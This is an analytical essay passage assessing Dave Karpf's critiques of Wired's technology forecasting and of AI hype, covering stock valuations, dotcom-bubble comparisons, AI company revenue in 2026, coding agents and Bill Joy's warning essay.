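Wired also recognised the web early. In October 1994 it described Mosaic, a new web browser, as not the most direct or powerful way to find information online but "merely the most pleasurable". Streeter (2022) notes in *The Moment of Wired* that this was ten months before the browser company Netscape sold shares to the public, a sale that helped start the dotcom boom. The article judged Mosaic by whether people enjoyed using it, which would also have been a useful way to judge DigiScents.

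### A bet on collapse

Pessimists made bad forecasts in Wired too. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, the executive editor, interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, who had written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early 1800s. Sale was known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer. He believed industrial civilisation would collapse within a few decades, and Kelly pressed him for a date. Sale recalls in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019) that he hadn't thought about it and "blurted out" 2020 because it reminded him of eye tests and seemed far away. Kelly then pulled out a cheque for $1,000.

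The bet, as recorded by Elon University, was that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters", meaning a worldwide collapse of currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and sizeable environmental disasters. Sale also wrote a cheque, and Bill Patrick, who edited both men's books, held the money.

Patrick gave his decision on the last day of 2020, and Kelly (2021) published it in full in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Patrick ruled for Sale on the environment, citing fires, floods, melting ice and record heat. He ruled for Kelly on the economy because the main currencies were sound and the Dow had recently hit 30,000. He called the war between rich and poor a toss-up, with an edge to Sale. But Sale needed all three disasters at once to win the bet, so Kelly won in what Patrick called "a squeaker".

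Sale refused to accept the result. He told Steven Levy of Wired, in remarks quoted by Rad Geek, that the trajectory of disasters had brought the world much closer to his prediction. Kelly called him a cad. Yet Sale had admitted in 2019 that the collapse hadn't come, and the details he gave Kelly in 1995 were plainly wrong. He had said that the dollar and the yen would be worthless, and that Australia and much of Africa would be unlivable. The contest was close only because Kelly had bet on "not even close", a phrase he later called a poor choice for a bet. Kelly offered double or nothing on the next 25 years, which he expects to bring unprecedented prosperity, but Sale did not accept.

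### Counting the misses

Anyone can list embarrassing predictions by either technology's optimists or its sceptics. A list in Scientific American includes Fortune and Time writing off Apple in February 1996. The astronomer Clifford Stoll argued in 1995 that online shopping would never be viable. Someone who read only these examples would conclude that sceptics are always wrong about technology.

Karpf's examples have the same limitation, because he doesn't count how many predictions came true and how many failed. Twenty bad misses would be damning out of 25 predictions but unremarkable out of 2,000. The misses he discusses are also unlikely to be typical, because editors put the boldest claims on the cover, bold claims fail more often than cautious ones, and people remember the absurd failures best. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to pick issues at random, list every checkable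 forecast before looking up what happened, and ideally have a second person grade them.

The programmer Dan Luu graded famous futurists on predictions that were old enough to check, starting from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid handpicking them. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for forecasting ever faster progress, scored 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The others' predictions were too vague, too distant or too few for Luu to give a meaningful percentage. Alvin Toffler's were mostly too vague, but Luu noted that he tended to call trends unstoppable just before they stopped.

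For comparison, Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004 and gave him 4.5 points. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Their most common idea was that exponential growth would continue, which is evidence from outside Wired for Karpf's fourth explanation. Luu describes how a futurist can make 500 predictions, get 20 right, and build a reputation by mentioning only the 20.

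The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Luu points out. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory after finding nobody on the Wikipedia list with a good record. He also read only about half of Kaku's book. Caplan mostly bets against unlikely events, so readers can learn little from his perfect record about how to foresee a big change. Caplan also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

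The scores also depend heavily on how strict the grader is. Yegge's 50 per cent rises to between 78 and 89 per cent if he gets credit for being right about the general direction. Kurzweil's admirers put his accuracy at 86 per cent and count predictions that were a year or two off as "essentially correct", but Luu checked the list they cited and put it at 7 per cent.

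## What Karpf infers about AI, and how it has held up

Karpf bases his argument about AI on the point that people can make money from a wrong forecast for as long as others believe it. He thinks technology companies owe much of their market value to what he calls futurity, the sense that a company or industry belongs to the future. A high share price helps them now, even if the promised products never arrive.

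### Futurity and share prices

Karpf offered this "working hypothesis" in January 2024 because he could not otherwise make sense of the previous two years. Technology shares had plunged in 2022, after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and investors began asking whether the companies' profits justified their prices. Karpf had taken the fall for a long-overdue correction. But in 2023 the shares won back much of what they had lost, and a few ended higher than they had started. He gave these prices, in dollars:

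| | Start of 2022 | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 145 | 88 | 139 |
| Amazon | 170 | 84 | 152 |
| Apple | 181 | 130 | 192 |
| Microsoft | 336 | 240 | 376 |
| Netflix | 597 | 295 | 487 |
| Tesla | 400 | 123 | 248 |
| Uber | 42 | 25 | 61.50 |
| Bitcoin | 47,733 | 16,583 | 42,645 |

The tech industry's news in 2023 had been mostly bad. The metaverse flopped, venture capitalists started a run on their own bank, and the best-known cryptocurrency bosses ended up in court. Interest rates stayed high, which left most startups short of money. Karpf saw generative AI as the one bright spot, and even that was losing money. He concluded that AI had once again given the industry a story about limitless future income, and that investors and trading algorithms had responded to it. He compares futurity to an invisible gas that everyone in the room breathes in.

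The prices did move together, as he would expect. But Bitcoin more than doubled without any connection to AI, and Apple passed its old price with no generative AI product to sell. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, and by December investors expected interest rates to fall. Karpf left out the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares more than tripled that year and would have been the clearest example of an AI boom. Nvidia's sales were soaring too, so its investors were responding to more than a story about AI. Investors' mood can clearly lift a whole sector, but we can't tell from two years of prices how much of this rise came from AI.

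### Parallels in the archive

In a passage from October 2024 that the blog ayjay (2024) reproduced, Karpf called the approach of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking". He described a pitch in which entrepreneurs say they have solved the hard problems and only the details remain, so people should spend billions now and make trillions later. He traced the same pitch through the dotcom boom, nanotechnology in the 2000s, and cryptocurrency and robotics in the 2010s.

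Karpf singles out Chris Anderson's "The End of Theory" (2008) as newly relevant. Anderson, then Wired's editor, declared that huge datasets were making theory and the scientific method obsolete. He argued that scientists would not need to know why two things went together if a computer could find and use the pattern. Karpf wrote in 2023 that the AI future and the Big Data future were different, "but they certainly do rhyme." Anderson was wrong about science, where researchers still test explanations. Within five years, Google's attempt to track flu from search terms had badly overestimated the number of cases. He was closer to the truth about language, since chatbots learned to translate and write from patterns in text, without linguists supplying the rules.

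Karpf also recommends Jason Tanz's 2016 article "The End of Code" as a good precursor of the current breakthroughs. Tanz reported on neural networks, which programmers train on examples instead of writing out every instruction. So the archive contains at least one early, fairly accurate account of where AI was going.

In 2023 Peter Leyden, who co-wrote "The Long Boom", started a project on "The Many, Many Positive Possibilities of Generative AI". He gathered people from Silicon Valley to imagine how AI could bring abundance, and again called for a "positive reframe". Karpf accepted that Leyden was sincere and his colleagues well-intentioned, but thought the exercise distracted people from deciding who would control the technology and who would profit from it. He wanted new institutions and new rules rather than "optimism or pessimism".

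Karpf made his fullest criticism of AI forecasts in March 2025, in reply to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. Klein had written that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, was close. In *On the miraculous tradition in silicon*, Karpf objected that this forecast was suspiciously convenient. The American government was cutting its own staff and the climate was getting worse, and the forecast was that a technology that could fix both would soon arrive.

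By Karpf's account, investors such as Altman assume that AGI will arrive within a decade, then work out what must happen first. They reason that larger models will need far more chips and electricity, so breakthroughs in chipmaking and nuclear fusion must be coming, and investors should fund the startups most likely to make them. Karpf considers this a reasonable way to place bets and a good way to plot a novel. He objects when governments rely on it, for example by dismissing air traffic staff on the assumption that AI will be able to replace them in time. Scientists who solve one hard problem usually find several more behind it, and they can't promise when a breakthrough will come.

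This is a strong argument against policies that fail if a breakthrough is late. It gives little reason to doubt that the breakthrough will come, since a convenient forecast can still be true. Karpf admitted this, writing of the believers that "perhaps this time they will turn out to be right."

### Three stories of the dotcom crash

By 2025 even Altman was saying AI was in a bubble. In an October essay, *It's Giving Enron*, Karpf replied that people draw different lessons from the dotcom crash depending on which part of it they remember.

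Altman was thinking of the overvalued startups. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, became the emblem of the dot-com crash when its shares failed to take off. Chewy succeeded with the same idea years later. In Altman's version of the comparison, AI has many companies like Pets.com, but OpenAI can hope to be like Amazon, which survived.

Telecom companies such as Global Crossing, by contrast, went bankrupt because they laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable while underestimating their costs and overestimating demand. George Gilder, a technology writer, had encouraged them by forecasting a "Moore's Law for bandwidth", with capacity growing the way computing power had. Karpf calls Gilder "catastrophically wrong". That is fair from the point of view of people who bought telecom shares, but capacity did grow enormously. The companies had built it long before enough customers would pay for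 it. Other firms then bought the cables cheaply and used them, so people who see AI as another telecom bubble tend not to worry much about bankruptcies.

Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts behind complicated accounts. Karpf thinks the complexity was deliberate. Junior bankers couldn't make sense of the numbers, but their bosses wanted a share of the business, so they overruled the junior bankers.

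He saw signs of all three in AI. For a year the data centres had reminded him mostly of Global Crossing, since he couldn't see how users paying between nothing and $20 a month would cover the cost. Then Nvidia said it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's products. OpenAI also agreed to buy $78 billion of chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival, and would receive a tenth of AMD in return. These circular deals persuaded him that Enron was now the closest match. He added that the deals weren't necessarily fraudulent and that he was "not a finance guy".

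Mistakes in the essay support this last remark. Karpf put AI investment at about 40 per cent of American economic activity, which would be about $12 trillion a year. Estimates of that size were for AI investment's share of economic growth. He also suggested that two companies passing $100 billion back and forth have a net effect of zero. But in the deal between Nvidia and OpenAI, Nvidia would have to make and deliver chips, and would own part of OpenAI afterwards. Whether the deal created any value would depend on what OpenAI's customers paid to use those chips.

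The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *What kind of AI bubble are we in*, agreed with Karpf that the financing deserved the most attention. A reader replying to Karpf thought the financing resembled Nortel's more than Enron's. Nortel was one of several equipment makers, including Lucent, that lent customers the money to buy their products. Lucent signed a $2 billion equipment and finance agreement with the wireless company Winstar in 1998, according to Where's Your Ed At's *AI Is Really Weird*. Wired praised Winstar's small white antennas in 1999 as the start of a new era in telecommunications, but the company had failed two years later.

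Lucent is a better comparison than Enron, which concealed what it owed, because Nvidia and OpenAI announced their arrangement publicly. A supplier that openly finances its customers can still lose both its money and its future sales if they fail. Karpf seems to have moved toward this view. In May 2026 he published *What Sort of AI Bubble Are We In?*, subtitled "Think broadband. Or, potentially, the 2008 housing market."

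### The money in 2026

Karpf doubted the data centres because the mass public paid very little for AI, but AI companies found customers who pay much more. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *We Are All Junior Talent Now*, counted more than 11,900 customers who each spend over $100,000 a year with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) dismissed the idea that such revenue was made up, because inventing it would be securities fraud and Anthropic was about to publish audited accounts.

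These sales changed some people's minds, including the journalist Derek Thompson's. He had expected AI to follow the usual pattern of a new technology, in which companies build too fast and the revenue comes too late. In 2026 he decided that AI was a rare exception, with record spending and record revenue at the same time. He now prefers to compare it with the early years of electricity, when suppliers struggled to keep up with demand.

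The spending on AI gives more cause for concern. In May, Washington Monthly's *An AI Crash Is Coming. What Then* (2026) reported that the United States had roughly 3,000 operating data centres and at least 1,500 more planned, and doubted that the industry could support so many. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's finance chief feared the company might be unable to pay for future computing if revenue grew too slowly.

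OpenAI's position was harder to judge because by mid-2026 it had not published a revenue figure for some time. Evans understood that its annualised revenue had recently passed $30 billion, while Anthropic's had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic counts its sales before deducting payments to the partners that run its models, and OpenAI counts them after.

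Karpf was wrong to doubt that anyone would pay enough to matter, and none of these figures points to hidden debts like Enron's. His older comparison with Global Crossing has held up better. Thompson reports that the large cloud companies currently can't supply enough computing for their customers. The telecom companies also had growing traffic while they were building, but they failed because it didn't grow as fast as their plans required. Anthropic and OpenAI are also betting that demand will grow as fast as they have planned, and a few quarters of slower growth would hurt them badly.

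The best evidence for futurity comes from the companies that own shares in AI firms. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia booked $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because accounting rules count a rise in the value of such holdings as income. The gains raised the combined earnings of the companies in the S&P 500 index by about 12 per cent. Higher valuations produced higher earnings, which helped to justify high share prices. If OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower price, the process would reverse.

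### Capability and pace

Karpf's record on the technology itself is worse. He restated the slowdown thesis in 2024. In his reply to Klein in March 2025, he wrote in passing that "naive scaling laws", the expectation that models will keep improving predictably as they get bigger, had failed. That August, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, he titled a post *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*.

AI kept improving quickly, especially at programming, as Karpf came to accept. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, the month Karpf replied to Klein, METR reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. The tasks are mostly software work.

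Karpf was partly right about scaling laws. They describe how much better a model predicts text as it grows and trains on more data, but they don't predict which practical skills it will gain. Each further improvement also takes more computing power than the last. But companies found other ways to improve their models, such as training them to work through a problem step by step, so the limits of scaling alone were no reason to expect AI to stall.

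Karpf also distrusted the forecasts of AI insiders, who tend to believe in the technology and have money at stake. That is a good reason to check their claims. But he acknowledged in his reply to Klein that insiders had information he lacked, and the enthusiasts turned out to be largely right about coding agents.

None of this proves that daily life is changing faster, and Karpf's thesis was mostly about consumer products. But it weakens his point that the same few companies stay on top. By mid-2026, investors valued Anthropic, founded in 2021, at $965 billion. The older giants still haven't lost their place, since Alphabet and Amazon own part of Anthropic and AI companies depend on Nvidia's chips.

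Karpf revised his view in early 2026. In January he wrote a post called *What comes next, if Claude Code is as good as people say*, about Anthropic's programming agent, which writes and runs software on request. The subtitle was still gloomy: "First comes the novelty, then comes the corrosion." A month later he said it was worth assuming a "step-change" in what such tools could do. But in March he asked in a headline whether AI could replace social science researchers, and answered, "No. No it can't. Come on, now."

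### Coding agents and the public

Karpf accepted that the agents might be very good, but in *You Can't Make Me Vibecode* he asked who would want them. (To vibecode is to make software by describing it to an AI.) He went back to a 1999 essay by the novelist Neal Stephenson, who compared Windows to a station wagon and the free operating system Linux to a free tank. The essay convinced Karpf that everyone would end up using Linux, but he never got round to installing it. Linux and other open-source software now run much of the web, but most people's relationship with their computers has stayed the same.

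Karpf expects coding agents to follow the same pattern. He argues that they may take over the software industry and then abruptly stop spreading, because programmers want power over their computers and most other people want convenience. When he asked his students what apps they would like to make, only one had an idea, a program to organise her wardrobe like the one in the film *Clueless*, and she then said she would rather just download it. Karpf made the same objection to Jon Katz's 1997 account of digital citizens.

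Karpf was right about the software industry. Cal Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, surveyed more than 300 developers, and most had changed how they worked because of AI. One engineer, a former sceptic, estimated that a week's task now took two days. Karpf's prediction about everyone else is less certain, because an agent can remove the inconvenience that put people off Linux. Karpf's student wanted a finished app without the work of making it, and an agent that builds one from a single sentence comes close to that. A reader of Karpf's post listed several programs he would like, including one that shows his friends' Facebook posts in date order.

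Karpf also wrote that agents had to win over the masses "or else the finances don't work out". Anthropic's growth weakens that claim, because much of its revenue comes from large customers. Agents could be worth a great deal even if people used them only at work.

Karpf does not treat AI as another metaverse. In 2021 he argued in Wired that virtual reality's main problem was a lack of demand, and Meta went on to spend more than $80 billion without disproving it. When critics of AI celebrated the metaverse's final collapse in March 2026, Karpf told them in *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now* not to take the comparison too far. People do use chatbots, some compulsively. He now worries about overreliance, with companies overspending, products doing harm in areas such as medicine and therapy, and users losing skills or even their grip on reality.

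### Warnings about AI

Karpf wrote in his 2023 criticism of Leyden that he was "not worried about the AI Apocalypse." He feared instead that a few big companies would take the money out of journalism and make the internet "an even bigger trash fire than it already is". He thought the science fiction writer Ted Chiang was right to ask whether AI would be the new McKinsey, a consultancy that helps managers avoid blame for cutting jobs.

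Wired published a much darker warning in April 2000, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us." Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, asked whether intelligent machines would replace humanity. He feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research. Karpf calls the essay iconic and includes it in his selection from the archive.

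Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil, whom he had met at a conference George Gilder hosted. He took the optimists' timetable from Kurzweil and drew a frightening conclusion from it. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) generalizes from this, objecting that AI doomers are an offshoot of techno-optimism. Both groups expect enormous changes soon and disagree only about whether people will like them. If so, every late or failed technology in Wired counts against the doomers too. Warnings can also add to futurity, since a product that might end the world sounds very valuable.

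The best reply is that Wired's optimists often expected technology too soon and gave too little thought to what might go wrong and who would be in charge. Only the mistake about timing counts against the doomers, and AI has recently advanced too quickly for the delays of the 1990s to be much of a guide. The neglect of dangers is a reason to take warnings more seriously, and the list of dangers in "The Long Boom" does not look too long now.

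The reply is stronger for AI than it would have been for nanotechnology, where the self-copying machines Joy feared never appeared. But whether people will be able to control very capable AI systems depends on how the systems behave and how well the safeguards work, which old magazines can't show. Karpf's own rule for Cassandras is to check the evidence for both the problem and the proposed remedy, but he dismissed the AI apocalypse in a sentence without checking either. The institutions and rules he wants for journalism and fair competition could also help contain the dangers he doesn't worry about, if governments gave the institutions the power to inspect AI systems as well as company accounts.
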